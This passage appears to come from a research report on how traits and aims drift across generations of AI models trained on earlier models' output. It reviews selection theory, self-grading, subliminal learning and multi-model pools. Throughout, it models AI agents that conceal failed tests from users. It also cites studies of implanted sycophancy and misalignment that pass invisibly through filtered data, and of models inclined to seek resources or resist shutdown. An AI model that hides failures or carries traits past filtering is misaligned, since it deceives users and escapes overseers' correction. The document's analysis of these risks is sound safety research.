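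A grader also can't select for a value if its verdicts don't depend on that value. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning usually set the stances, often early in training. Fine-tuning one small Llama model on real chat conversations raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values, though one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Preference training could reshape the model's stances when the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in values.

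### Two graders who disagree

Real training often serves more than one set of preferences. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop with two selectors, an owner who develops the model and a public that uses it. In each round, the owner selects from the model's output, and the next model trains on that selection. The public then selects from the new model's output, and its choices go into a shared pool of data. Each selector uses the exp(r) rule with its own fixed scores.

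The paper's theorems cover three cases. If the owner and the public have the same favourites, the lineage collapses onto them exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the answers that both rate highest survive. If there is no overlap, only the owner's favourites can survive, and the public determines which of them do.

The advantage for the owner deserves a check, because in the paper's equations the next model's distribution depends only on the owner's selection. Taken literally, the public would have no influence at all, and the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues would apply to the owner's scores alone. The public can affect the lineage only if its selections reach the training data. Suppose that they do, and that both selectors filter the data before each training run. In the large-pool limit,

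p(t+1) ∝ p(t) × exp(r_owner) × exp(r_public) = p(t) × exp(r_owner + r_public).

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the owner gains nothing by selecting first. The lineage ends on the answers with the highest summed score. Any favourites the two selectors share also have the highest sum, so the outcome differs from the published result only when they share none.

For example, suppose an owner scores silence about a failed test at 1, a hedged report at 0.9 and a full report at 0. The public scores them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Under the owner-first theorem, the lineage ends up silent. If it followed the summed scores instead, it would end up giving hedged reports, which neither side ranks first. Summing would also reward exaggeration, because a selector could pull the result towards its favourite by multiplying its scores. Falahati and colleagues prove that in their model neither side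 gains from misreporting its preferences.

Their simulations do return the public's choices to the training pool, and they show some advantage for the owner. In one simulation, the owner and the public each prefer points inside their own circle, and the circles do not touch. The points ended up in the owner's circle, on the side the public liked better. The summed score is equally high at the near edges of both circles, so it does not explain why the points ended up in the owner's circle. The simulation's design may explain it, because the public added only 50 points per round to a pool that began with 1,000, and the owner chose from this pool just before each training run.

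A second experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, and preferences about reply length. When the owner's and the public's preferences conflicted, replies settled at around four words. The public wanted five or six. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result was either a compromise or within the owner's range.

#### Choosing between graders at random

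A different arrangement preserves both graders' favourites by choosing one grader at random for each pick. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), the first grader is chosen with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If each grader gives low scores to the other's favourites, the lineage settles into a mixture of the two sets of favourites, with shares close to q and 1 − q. The mixture is stable because each grader keeps filling its share of the training set with its own favourites, even if they become less common in the model's output.

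This depends on the pool containing some of those favourites. The selection factor is at most K, so if the other grader almost never picks them, they can recover after becoming rare only if q is greater than 1/K. With pools of two, the favourites of a grader that makes fewer than half the picks would then disappear.

The group's experiments with CIFAR-10 show how easily a minority grader's influence can disappear. The group used entropy to measure how evenly the images were spread over the ten classes, where zero means a single class and 2.3 means a perfectly even spread. With two graders that each made half the picks, entropy ended at 1.10, and with five equal graders it ended at 1.69. When one of the two graders made only 30 per cent of the picks, entropy ended at 0.04, about the same as with a single grader. A population could therefore keep a minority grader in its training process and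 still lose nearly everything that grader was meant to protect.

#### The impossibility theorem

*The Alignment Game* also contains an impossibility theorem. When owner and public have different favourites, no recursive Bradley-Terry selection is supposed to achieve all of the following at once:

- full coverage, meaning that answers only the owner rates highest and answers only the public rates highest both survive;
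- symmetric influence, meaning that the result would be the same if the two selectors swapped preferences;
- independence from the start, meaning that any first model able to give every answer leads to the same result.

The theorem doesn't seem to apply when graders are chosen at random, at least in a simple case. In this case there are two possible answers, each grader prefers a different one, their scores are mirror images, and a coin toss decides which grader makes each pick. Direct calculation shows that the large-pool recursion converges to an even split from any starting mixture that contains both answers. Both answers therefore survive, and neither swapping the graders nor changing the starting mixture affects the outcome. It is therefore safer to treat the theorem as a result about graders who select in a fixed order.

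If each grader has several favourites with equal scores, random choice can preserve the balance between graders, but the balance among one grader's favourites still comes from the first model. A lineage with many acceptable behaviours would therefore keep accidental traits of that model even if the grading were perfectly even-handed.

### Models that grade themselves

A population without human graders would probably use its own models as judges. A model judge may be biased toward typical text, meaning text to which it assigns a high probability. *The Alignment Game* mentions a related criticism, that Bradley-Terry selection tends to reward very probable outputs over varied ones.

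The selection update shows how a taste for typical text would compound. If the score is c times the logarithm of the current model's own probability, then exp(r) = p(t)^c, and

p(t+1) ∝ p(t)^(1 + c).

A low sampling temperature produces the same sharpening, and a c of 0.25 corresponds to a temperature of 0.8. With c at 1, a disclosure rate of 70 per cent rises to 84, then 97, then 99.9 per cent over three generations. If the population kept the founding model as its grader, the rate would reach only 97 per cent in the third generation. A self-grading lineage narrows faster because its grader becomes more confident as the model does.

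Those figures were calculated as if disclosure were a single answer, but a model assigns a probability to each exact wording. Suppose that the agents disclose 70 per cent of failures, using a hundred equally common wordings, and conceal the rest by always writing "All done." Each disclosing text then has a probability of 0.7 per cent, against 30 per cent for the concealing text. With c at 1, the disclosure rate falls to about 5 per cent in one generation and to 0.003 per cent in two. Disclosure starts as the more common behaviour but declines because its probability is split across many wordings. A grader that prefers typical text would favour stock phrases and short replies, along with any aim that they happened to serve.

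Nor is typical text reliably correct, as the eigenvalue experiment of Feng and colleagues showed.

Self-preference is a different bias, in which a grader scores its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. In a closed loop where every candidate comes from the current model, a uniform bonus has no effect because it multiplies every candidate's weight by the same amount. It matters when the model's text competes with other text. If a tenth of the candidates come from outside and the grader doubles the weight of its own text, the outside share of the training set falls to about 5 per cent. The same bias could push out transcripts from earlier generations. Self-preference might therefore do the most damage by removing the data that would have kept the lineage from drifting.

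A grader might also judge transcripts by its aims. If the current model's aims include telling users about failures, it could select transcripts that disclose them and move the disclosure rate towards 100 per cent. Selection would then correct accidental departures from the aim. This works only if the grader's verdicts depend more on its aims than on its preferences in wording, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

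### Graders that change with the lineage

If the grader is fixed, someone who knows its scores and the first model could predict how the lineage will end up. But once the population retrains its grader, the grader's standard changes along with the lineage, so the first grader's scores no longer determine the outcome.

Wei and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features and the grader by a matching list of weights. An answer scores higher the more closely its features match the weights. After each generation, the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output, so features that are common in the output come to score higher. The equations represent human users whose tastes change with exposure, but they could also describe a reward model that developers refit to recent output.

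They prove that, without outside data, any answer can become the only one the model gives, with the grader's taste matching it. This happens if the answer starts with a large enough share and the grader's initial taste is close enough to it. The answer that remains need not be the one the first grader would have scored highest.

A calculation from their equations shows that the outcome can depend on how fast the grader changes. Suppose that the first model discloses 70 per cent of failures, and the first grader slightly favours concealment, by a weight of 1.22 to 1. Concealment takes over if the grader never changes, or if it moves a twentieth of the way towards the model's output in each generation. But if the grader moves halfway each time, it favours disclosure after one generation, and disclosure takes over.

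The experiments on images fit the theory but hardly test this part of it. When the grader initially favoured aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and when it initially favoured cats, cats came to dominate. But the grader moved only a hundredth of the way in each round of these main runs, so a fixed grader would very likely have produced the same collapse.

Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough outside data, training reaches the same endpoint from any starting point, even if the grader's standard changes. The guarantee is conservative. At the selection strength used in the experiments, it holds only if fewer than one example in ten billion is model-made. In practice, 10 per cent model-made data was safe, and the classes stayed nearly even whatever the grader's initial preference. The real limit must be higher than that, and it probably depends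 on how strongly the grader selects and how quickly its standard changes.

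## Whether behavioural traits grow, persist or fade across generations

The theorems about selection assume a known score for every answer, but nobody knows how a population of AI systems would score its own honesty. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving a language model a trait, training its successors on the text it writes, and measuring the trait in each generation. These traits are closer to aims than handwritten digits or perplexity are.

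### Seven implanted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven traits through repeated fine-tuning. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and "misalignment", which the researchers implanted with examples of reckless financial advice.

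Each lineage began with a model fine-tuned on a small set of model-written examples of the trait, sometimes only a couple of dozen. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on its answers. That copy wrote the answers for the next cycle. Because every cycle restarted from the original weights, the trait could reach the next generation only through the text.

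GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each generation's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if its trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

Traits rarely grew. In one set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how model-written text enters pretraining. Only 12 of these 270 runs met the threshold: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment.

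In the chat experiments, whether a trait grew could depend on small changes in the setup. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, the "lucky" trait, superstition, grew. With 26 seed examples, it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Two extra examples of superstition are unlikely to have made the model less superstitious, so the difference was more likely due to chance in very small training sets. With larger sets of 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. This is consistent with random drift, which weakens as sample size increases.

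The researchers also repeated the runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they retrained the seed model as well, it grew in only one of 170. The second result probably overstates how fragile the growth was, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait. With 14 examples of hopelessness, the seed model scored 5 per cent on the trait scale; with 16 it scored 40 per cent, and with 18 more than 80. Small chance differences in retraining could therefore leave a seed model with no trait to amplify. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 repeats, while the lucky trait grew again in none of 20. Some traits may therefore be much more prone to growth than the overall average suggests.

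A threshold of 15 points also cannot detect slow change. A trait that rose by half a point per cycle would gain ten points over 20 cycles and count as stable, but it would gain 75 points over 150 cycles. The experiments rule out rapid growth under most conditions, but they do not rule out a slow trend in a long lineage.

When traits did grow in these experiments, the models usually became less coherent. The lucky model ended up writing little except emojis, and the hopeless one repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, because a model that has broken down is not much of a threat. Models that became more sycophantic were an exception. They still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A population that tested its successors on practical work would therefore reject the emoji model but might keep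 a sycophantic one.

### Preference training and inherited weights

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the latest version better. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights. The bliss and lucky traits rose with each cycle, in some runs to an extreme level. Cynicism rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose.

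When each cycle instead restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. Only one configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large training set, produced growth, which stopped after the second cycle.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the starting weights matter so much. Let D be the distance between the current model and the original, measured in the log odds of showing the trait. The preference pairs contrast these two models, so the push they give is roughly proportional to D. If one cycle of training moves a model by c × D, then

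carried-over weights: D(t+1) = D(t) + c × D(t) = (1 + c) × D(t)

restarted weights: D(t+1) = c × D(t).

When each generation starts from the previous one's weights, the trait grows for any positive c. When each generation restarts from the original model, the trait grows only if c is greater than 1, meaning that one training cycle moves the original model further than all earlier training moved the previous generation. More data and a constant learning rate both increase c, which may be why only the configuration with both produced growth from a restart.

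Suppose the original agents conceal 30 per cent of their failed tests, the seed model conceals 35 per cent, and c is one half. If weights carry over from one cycle to the next, concealment reaches about 71 per cent after five cycles and 99 per cent after eight. With restarts, it returns to almost exactly 30 per cent after five cycles.

DPO penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. In these experiments, the reference for each cycle was the model that the cycle started from. When the weights carried over, the reference was therefore updated every cycle, so the penalty slowed change within each cycle but did not limit how far traits could drift overall.

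Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without resetting it and found no significant amplification, so inheriting weights was not enough to make traits grow. Imitation only gives a model a target to copy, whereas the preference pairs also push it away from the original. A population that kept training the same weights, and whose judges favoured recent work over old, would combine the two conditions under which traits grew. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of preference-training cycles that build on one another.

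#### Growth without mode collapse

In the DPO runs, the models expressed the trait in less predictable ways as it grew stronger. Their branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text, rose along with the trait. It later fell sharply in the three runs where coherence broke down.

A trait can therefore approach its maximum while the wording becomes more varied, so monitoring only the variety of the text would not reveal the change. The text did get worse in another way, as average sentence length fell sharply by the fourth cycle even where coherence scores stayed fairly high.

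All of these results come from small training sets and single-turn questions. The models had up to 70 billion parameters, but the main DPO runs used a model with four billion.

### Leanings that nobody implanted

Restarting from the original model tends to weaken an implanted trait, because the original model lacks it. Models also have political and social leanings of their own, which a restart brings back.

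Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, studied political lean in model lineages trained on tweets by US senators. They prepared five sets of human tweets that were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent left-wing. In each generation, they picked one of four base models with one to two billion parameters and fine-tuned a fresh copy on 4,000 texts from a growing pool. They then added the new model's tweets to the pool. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rate how far each tweet leaned left or right.

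Over 20 generations, the change in political lean depended on the human tweets. A strong lean in either direction shrank, a moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. The share of extreme tweets fell on both sides, the share of neutral tweets rose, and the share of moderate tweets held steady.

A single resting point slightly to the left of neutral could produce all three outcomes. Lineages that start to the right of neutral would move left, in some cases past neutral. Those that start between neutral and the resting point would become more left-wing, and those that start far to the left would move back towards the resting point. This is an inference from the averages, though it fits the proof that chains of Bayesian learners converge to their shared prior. If it is correct, "amplification" would mostly reflect where a lineage started and would be weak evidence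 of a self-reinforcing process.

In an earlier experiment, Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had written itself. According to Roe and colleagues, its political bias increased. The two results need not conflict, since GPT-2 may have a different resting point or may have started on the other side of one.

Kovač and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia text. The quality and variety of what a model later wrote for one site depended almost entirely on the human data from that site. Of 21 statistically significant effects, only three were effects of one site's data on text written for another. Kovač and colleagues did not measure political lean in this experiment, but if traits follow the same pattern, a lineage could lean one way in its social media posts and another in its encyclopaedia articles. An aim that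 guides a system across situations should not vary by site in this way.

#### Gender bias and general damage

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether gender bias grows in the same kind of loop. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on professional biographies written by people, and then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a new biography after seeing three human-written examples.

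The gender gap in the table measures how much the model's success at recognising a person's profession differs between biographies of men and women. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. In these runs, each round started from the previous round's weights.

| Round | Gender gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
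|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model shows serious damage. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while MMLU scores hardly changed. The later rounds are harder to interpret. In the few-shot version, the gap returned almost to its starting value as MMLU scores fell to chance level, perhaps because a model that recognises professions badly cannot show as large a gap in recognising them.

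Other measures of bias also gave conflicting results. In the seeded version, one measure doubled over the five rounds, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence ended slightly lower than it began. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows only that the model's own writing was easy for it to predict. Recursive training can strengthen a social bias, but the evidence does not show that it generally does.

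### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these experiments, the trait was visible in the training text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeat the procedure in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except properly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", which starts from the same weights but without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than a control student trained on ordinary number lists does.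 Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment.

#### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common. In outline, write the teacher's weights as the shared starting weights plus a small change Δ, which gave it the trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about J × Δ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

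step = η × Jᵀ × J × Δ,

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

step · Δ = η × |J × Δ|²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the training data are about, the step cannot take the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and it usually takes the student some way along it. If the student started from other weights, the same position in the network could have a quite different function, and the argument would not apply. Even with shared weights, it does not show how much of the trait arrives, since the student might mostly copy parts of Δ that have nothing to do with owls.

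*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to skills. A teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student from the same base model became better at counting letters after training on the answers. A student from a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control.

#### What later replications found

Subliminal learning occurs, but its strength varies greatly between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma3-4B, but saw almost nothing in Ministral-8B. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Students' preference for a few animals fell after they trained on number lists from teachers that loved those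 animals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama-3 students barely changed, even though the teacher's instruction could be approximately recovered from the same data.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. They found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They trained one student under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, and it mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers when tested with the same prompt. It did so in fewer than 1 per cent when the prompt called it Qwen, which makes the preference closer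 to a conditioned habit than to an aim.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute two of these limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and also found it between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19 per cent of students exceeded every control, and the median increase among them was less than one point.

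The mechanism remains unsettled. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers in a teacher's answers destroys the signal, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why. However, Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each one, and this kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia model family and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

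Tang and colleagues also tested the kind of training that NVIDIA used with its specialist teachers, in which the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities covered the word "bear" at every position, even though the text never mentioned bears. When they restricted training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, transfer fell sharply.

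#### How this affects the speed of drift

The earlier estimate of how fast aims drift counted only the transcripts that distinguish one aim from another. Through subliminal learning, a successor that shares its predecessor's starting weights may also pick up something about its predecessor's aims from the other transcripts. Its aims would then drift more slowly than the estimate implies.

The same channel would also make an unwanted trait harder to remove, because deleting every transcript that displayed it would not delete all the signal. Rebuilding the lineage on a different base model would probably weaken the channel, unless the new model learned directly from the old one's probabilities. Each of these experiments covers only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether small transfers build up or fade over many generations.

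### OpenAI's goblins

A habit in OpenAI's commercial models shows how a trait can persist across versions when developers reuse model output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Staff and users noticed an even larger increase with GPT-5.4.

The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many as other responses. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. When the company compared answers to the same problems, the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined.

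The habit did not stay within the personality. As goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The model shows the habit more often in its training attempts.
4. Developers use those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
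5. The model becomes still more inclined to show the habit.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples of them in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This is consistent with inheritance through reused output, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly.

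OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers. Doing so would require one model trained with only the reward and another trained with only the reused answers, and OpenAI describes neither. Its remedy does not separate them either, because the company both removed the reward and filtered the training data. However, the increase outside the Nerdy prompt suggests that a reward can spread a habit to new situations even without reused answers.

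A model's habit of mentioning goblins is a matter of wording and weak evidence about its aims. How OpenAI found the habit may matter more for a lineage without human overseers. No test score fell, and the company investigated because users and employees found the models odd. AI systems that shared the habit might not recognize it as odd.

### When answers hide a change

Almost all of these studies infer a trait from a model's answers, but answers can stay the same while the underlying tendency changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used medical advice to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, then asked questions such as whether the model would seek extra resources for itself or accept being shut down.

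With reasoning switched on, the model behaved as if it had been trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and its behaviour changed only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did measurements of its internal activity. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it was not hiding bad intentions. It seems to have overridden the altered tendency, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text still had some of this effect.

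Kaplan studied a single round of fine-tuning, not a lineage. In a lineage trained on reasoned answers, the overriding might work as a correction, because successors would learn from the good answers rather than the underlying tendency. But a successor with the same starting weights could still pick up the tendency through subliminal learning, even from answers that don't show it.

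## Many models learning from each other

Most experiments so far follow one model per generation. In a population of many AI models running at once, variety would also depend on whose output each successor trains on. Successors might train on a shared pool of all the models' transcripts, only on transcripts from their own lineage, or mostly on their own lineage's transcripts with a few from others.

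### Shared, isolated and exchanging lineages

Suppose that ten agents each disclose 70 per cent of their failed tests, and that each successor trains on 200 transcripts drawn at random from a shared pool of everything the ten agents wrote. All ten successors therefore learn the same average rate, give or take about three percentage points of sampling error. A habit peculiar to one agent becomes a small part of everyone's training data. The models stay alike, and their common rate drifts slowly because together they amount to a sample of 2,000. However, any behaviour that disappears from the pool is lost to the whole population.

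Isolated lineages narrow ten times faster, but by chance they can settle on different behaviours. The probability that all ten settle on the same one is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of such populations, disclosure and concealment both persist permanently in separate lineages.

Those surviving differences can preserve information about the founder. After 138 generations of isolation, a typical lineage is 32 points from the original 70 per cent, but the average of all ten is typically about ten points away. Pooling their transcripts at that stage would undo much of the drift. Pooling corrects only random errors, because a shared grader or learning bias would move all ten lineages, and their average, in the same direction.

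The geneticist Sewall Wright analysed the intermediate case in 1931 with his island model, in which separate populations exchange a few migrants. If there are many lineages, and each successor takes m of its training transcripts from other lineages, the share of the population's variety that lies between lineages settles at about

1/(2m + 1).

The fraction of variety that lies between lineages is the same as the fraction of diversity missing in Gilestro's formula for a fixed outside source. The result carries over because the average of many other lineages hardly changes, so it acts much like a fixed source for any one lineage. The fraction is a third with one incoming transcript per generation and 5 per cent with ten.

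With only ten lineages, the average of the others does change, so the calculation has to follow both kinds of variety. Let S be the chance that two transcripts from the same lineage differ, and D the chance that two from different lineages differ. To a close approximation, when m is much smaller than n,

S(t+1) = (1 − 1/n) × [S(t) + (2m/n) × (D(t) − S(t))]

D(t+1) = D(t) − (2m/9n) × (D(t) − S(t)),

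where n is the size of each training set and 9 is the number of other lineages. The table gives the results after 1,000 generations with n at 200. The last row uses the exact version, because the approximation fails when most transcripts come from elsewhere.

| Transcripts from other lineages, out of 200 | S, same lineage | D, different lineages | Share of variety between lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
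| 0 (isolated) | 0.3% | 42% | 99% |
| 1 | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 25% | 26% | 4% |
| 180 (shared pool) | 25% | 25% | under 1% |

Exchanging one transcript in 200 makes the population behave much more like a shared pool than like isolated lineages. The exchange keeps each lineage varied, but it removes the protection that isolation gave the population as a whole, because with any exchange all ten lineages eventually end on the same behaviour. This happens slowly. The remaining variety halves about every 2,000 generations with one exchanged transcript and every 1,400 with a shared pool.

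For aims, m counts only the transcripts that distinguish one aim from another, perhaps 200 out of several million. If a lineage took 1 per cent of its data from other lineages, perhaps because they had solved some useful problems, about two of those 200 transcripts would come from elsewhere. With many lineages, only a fifth of the variety would remain between them. Lineages could therefore become alike in their aims even if they exchanged data only for other reasons. If they also shared starting weights, subliminal learning could pass traits between them through transcripts that seem unrelated to aims.

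Separate graders would keep lineages different much more effectively than separate data. A grader with a two-to-one preference largely overrides the effect of a 1 per cent share of outside data, so two lineages whose graders have opposite preferences could exchange 1 per cent of their transcripts indefinitely and remain almost completely different.

### Dividing the data among more models

Models in a population may correct one another's mistakes if they have learned different things, a benefit the sampling mathematics leaves out. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, looked for this benefit in groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They ran the experiment once with OPT-125m and once with the smallest GPT-2.

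The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group, so each model in the group of sixteen trained on a sixteenth of it. After training, every model generated continuations of its own passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the continuations, then divided them equally among the models for the next round of training. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured the models' average perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

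Judged by its average performance up to each round, the single model did best only through the third round with OPT-125m and the second with GPT-2. Its perplexity then rose quickly. The sixteen models began with high perplexity because each had seen so little text, but they improved over time. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best with both kinds of model. The best number of models increased with the number of rounds, and it was still increasing when Hodel and West extended the OPT-125m runs to twenty rounds. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, sixteen models did best over ten rounds.

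They offer two explanations. A model learns little from text it already predicts well, but the same text may be informative to a model that was trained on different data. Dividing the data also gives each model less to train on per round, which helps once the text has become bad enough to do harm. This second effect doesn't depend on variety among the models, so the more of the result it explains, the weaker the evidence that variety helps.

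Some of the additional experiments suggest that variety does contribute. Changing the amount of text made little difference to a single model trained on its own output. With the same amount of training data, OPT-125m did better when paired with GPT-2 than with another copy of itself. Adding a second copy trained on the same data did not prevent collapse, so having more models was not enough by itself.

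The models are tiny by current standards, and human-written passages served as prompts in every round, so human text still entered the loop. "Diversity" in the study means the number of models, and Hodel and West created it by dividing up the data. That number stays at sixteen even if the sixteen models become alike, which a shared pool should cause. In every group, perplexity scores varied less across passages at the end than at the beginning.

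Perplexity on Wikipedia also measures knowledge of a fixed text, and each model had learned a different part of it. Pooling helps in that case because the parts are complementary. Two lineages with different aims may have nothing complementary to pool, and a low perplexity would not show which aim had survived the pooling.

### When stricter selection backfires

When models with different graders share data, each grader's choices also affect the other models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models whose users have different preferences. Each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected model output and model output that people have selected, and some of this output comes from the other model. If the share of real data is large enough, the pair settles into a stable state. The paper examines how this state changes when one model receives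 more selected data.

For an isolated model, more selection brings the output closer to what its users prefer. With two models, it can lower the reward of either one, including the model that received the extra selected data. Zhang and colleagues prove that more selection raises a model's own reward if two conditions hold together:

- Training on the selected data must push the model in nearly the same direction as its users' reward.
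- The feedback through the other model must not turn that push too far aside.

The directions have to match more closely when the feedback causes more distortion. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection may still help when they aren't met. The requirement for the other model's reward is similar, but it applies to the direction of the push after it has passed through the link between the models.

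A small invented case in the style of their equations shows how selection can defeat itself. Suppose one agent's graders favour test reports that disclose failures and are also short. Selection directly raises disclosure by one unit and shortens the reports by two. A second agent learns from these reports to write summaries of a fixed length, and it mentions 0.8 units fewer failures for every unit of length the reports lose. The first agent also trains on those summaries and picks up their lower disclosure. Its final change in disclosure is

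1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.

The graders chose reports that disclosed more, but the agent ends up disclosing less than if they had made no selection at all.

The paper illustrates the reversal with a linked text model and image model, but their supposed stable state is unstable. By direct calculation, any deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both models, so repeated training would move them away from that state. The invented case has weaker feedback and does settle, so a reversal doesn't require an unstable system.

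Zhang and colleagues also found a reversal in an experiment with two image generators, one rewarded for warm colours and the other for cool colours. Half of each training set was real photographs at first. The researchers then added more selected images to the first model's training data. Its reward rose when at most 30 per cent of its model-made data came from the other model, but fell in a setting with a larger share. When each model depended heavily on the other, both rewards stayed low and extra selection made little difference.

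The second model's reward tended to fall when all its model-made data came from the first. It rose in one setting where the second model depended less on the first. These results cover colour preferences in six settings, so the 30 per cent figure is not a general threshold. But they suggest that a lineage that gets much of its data from lineages with different standards could weaken an aim by selecting for it more heavily.

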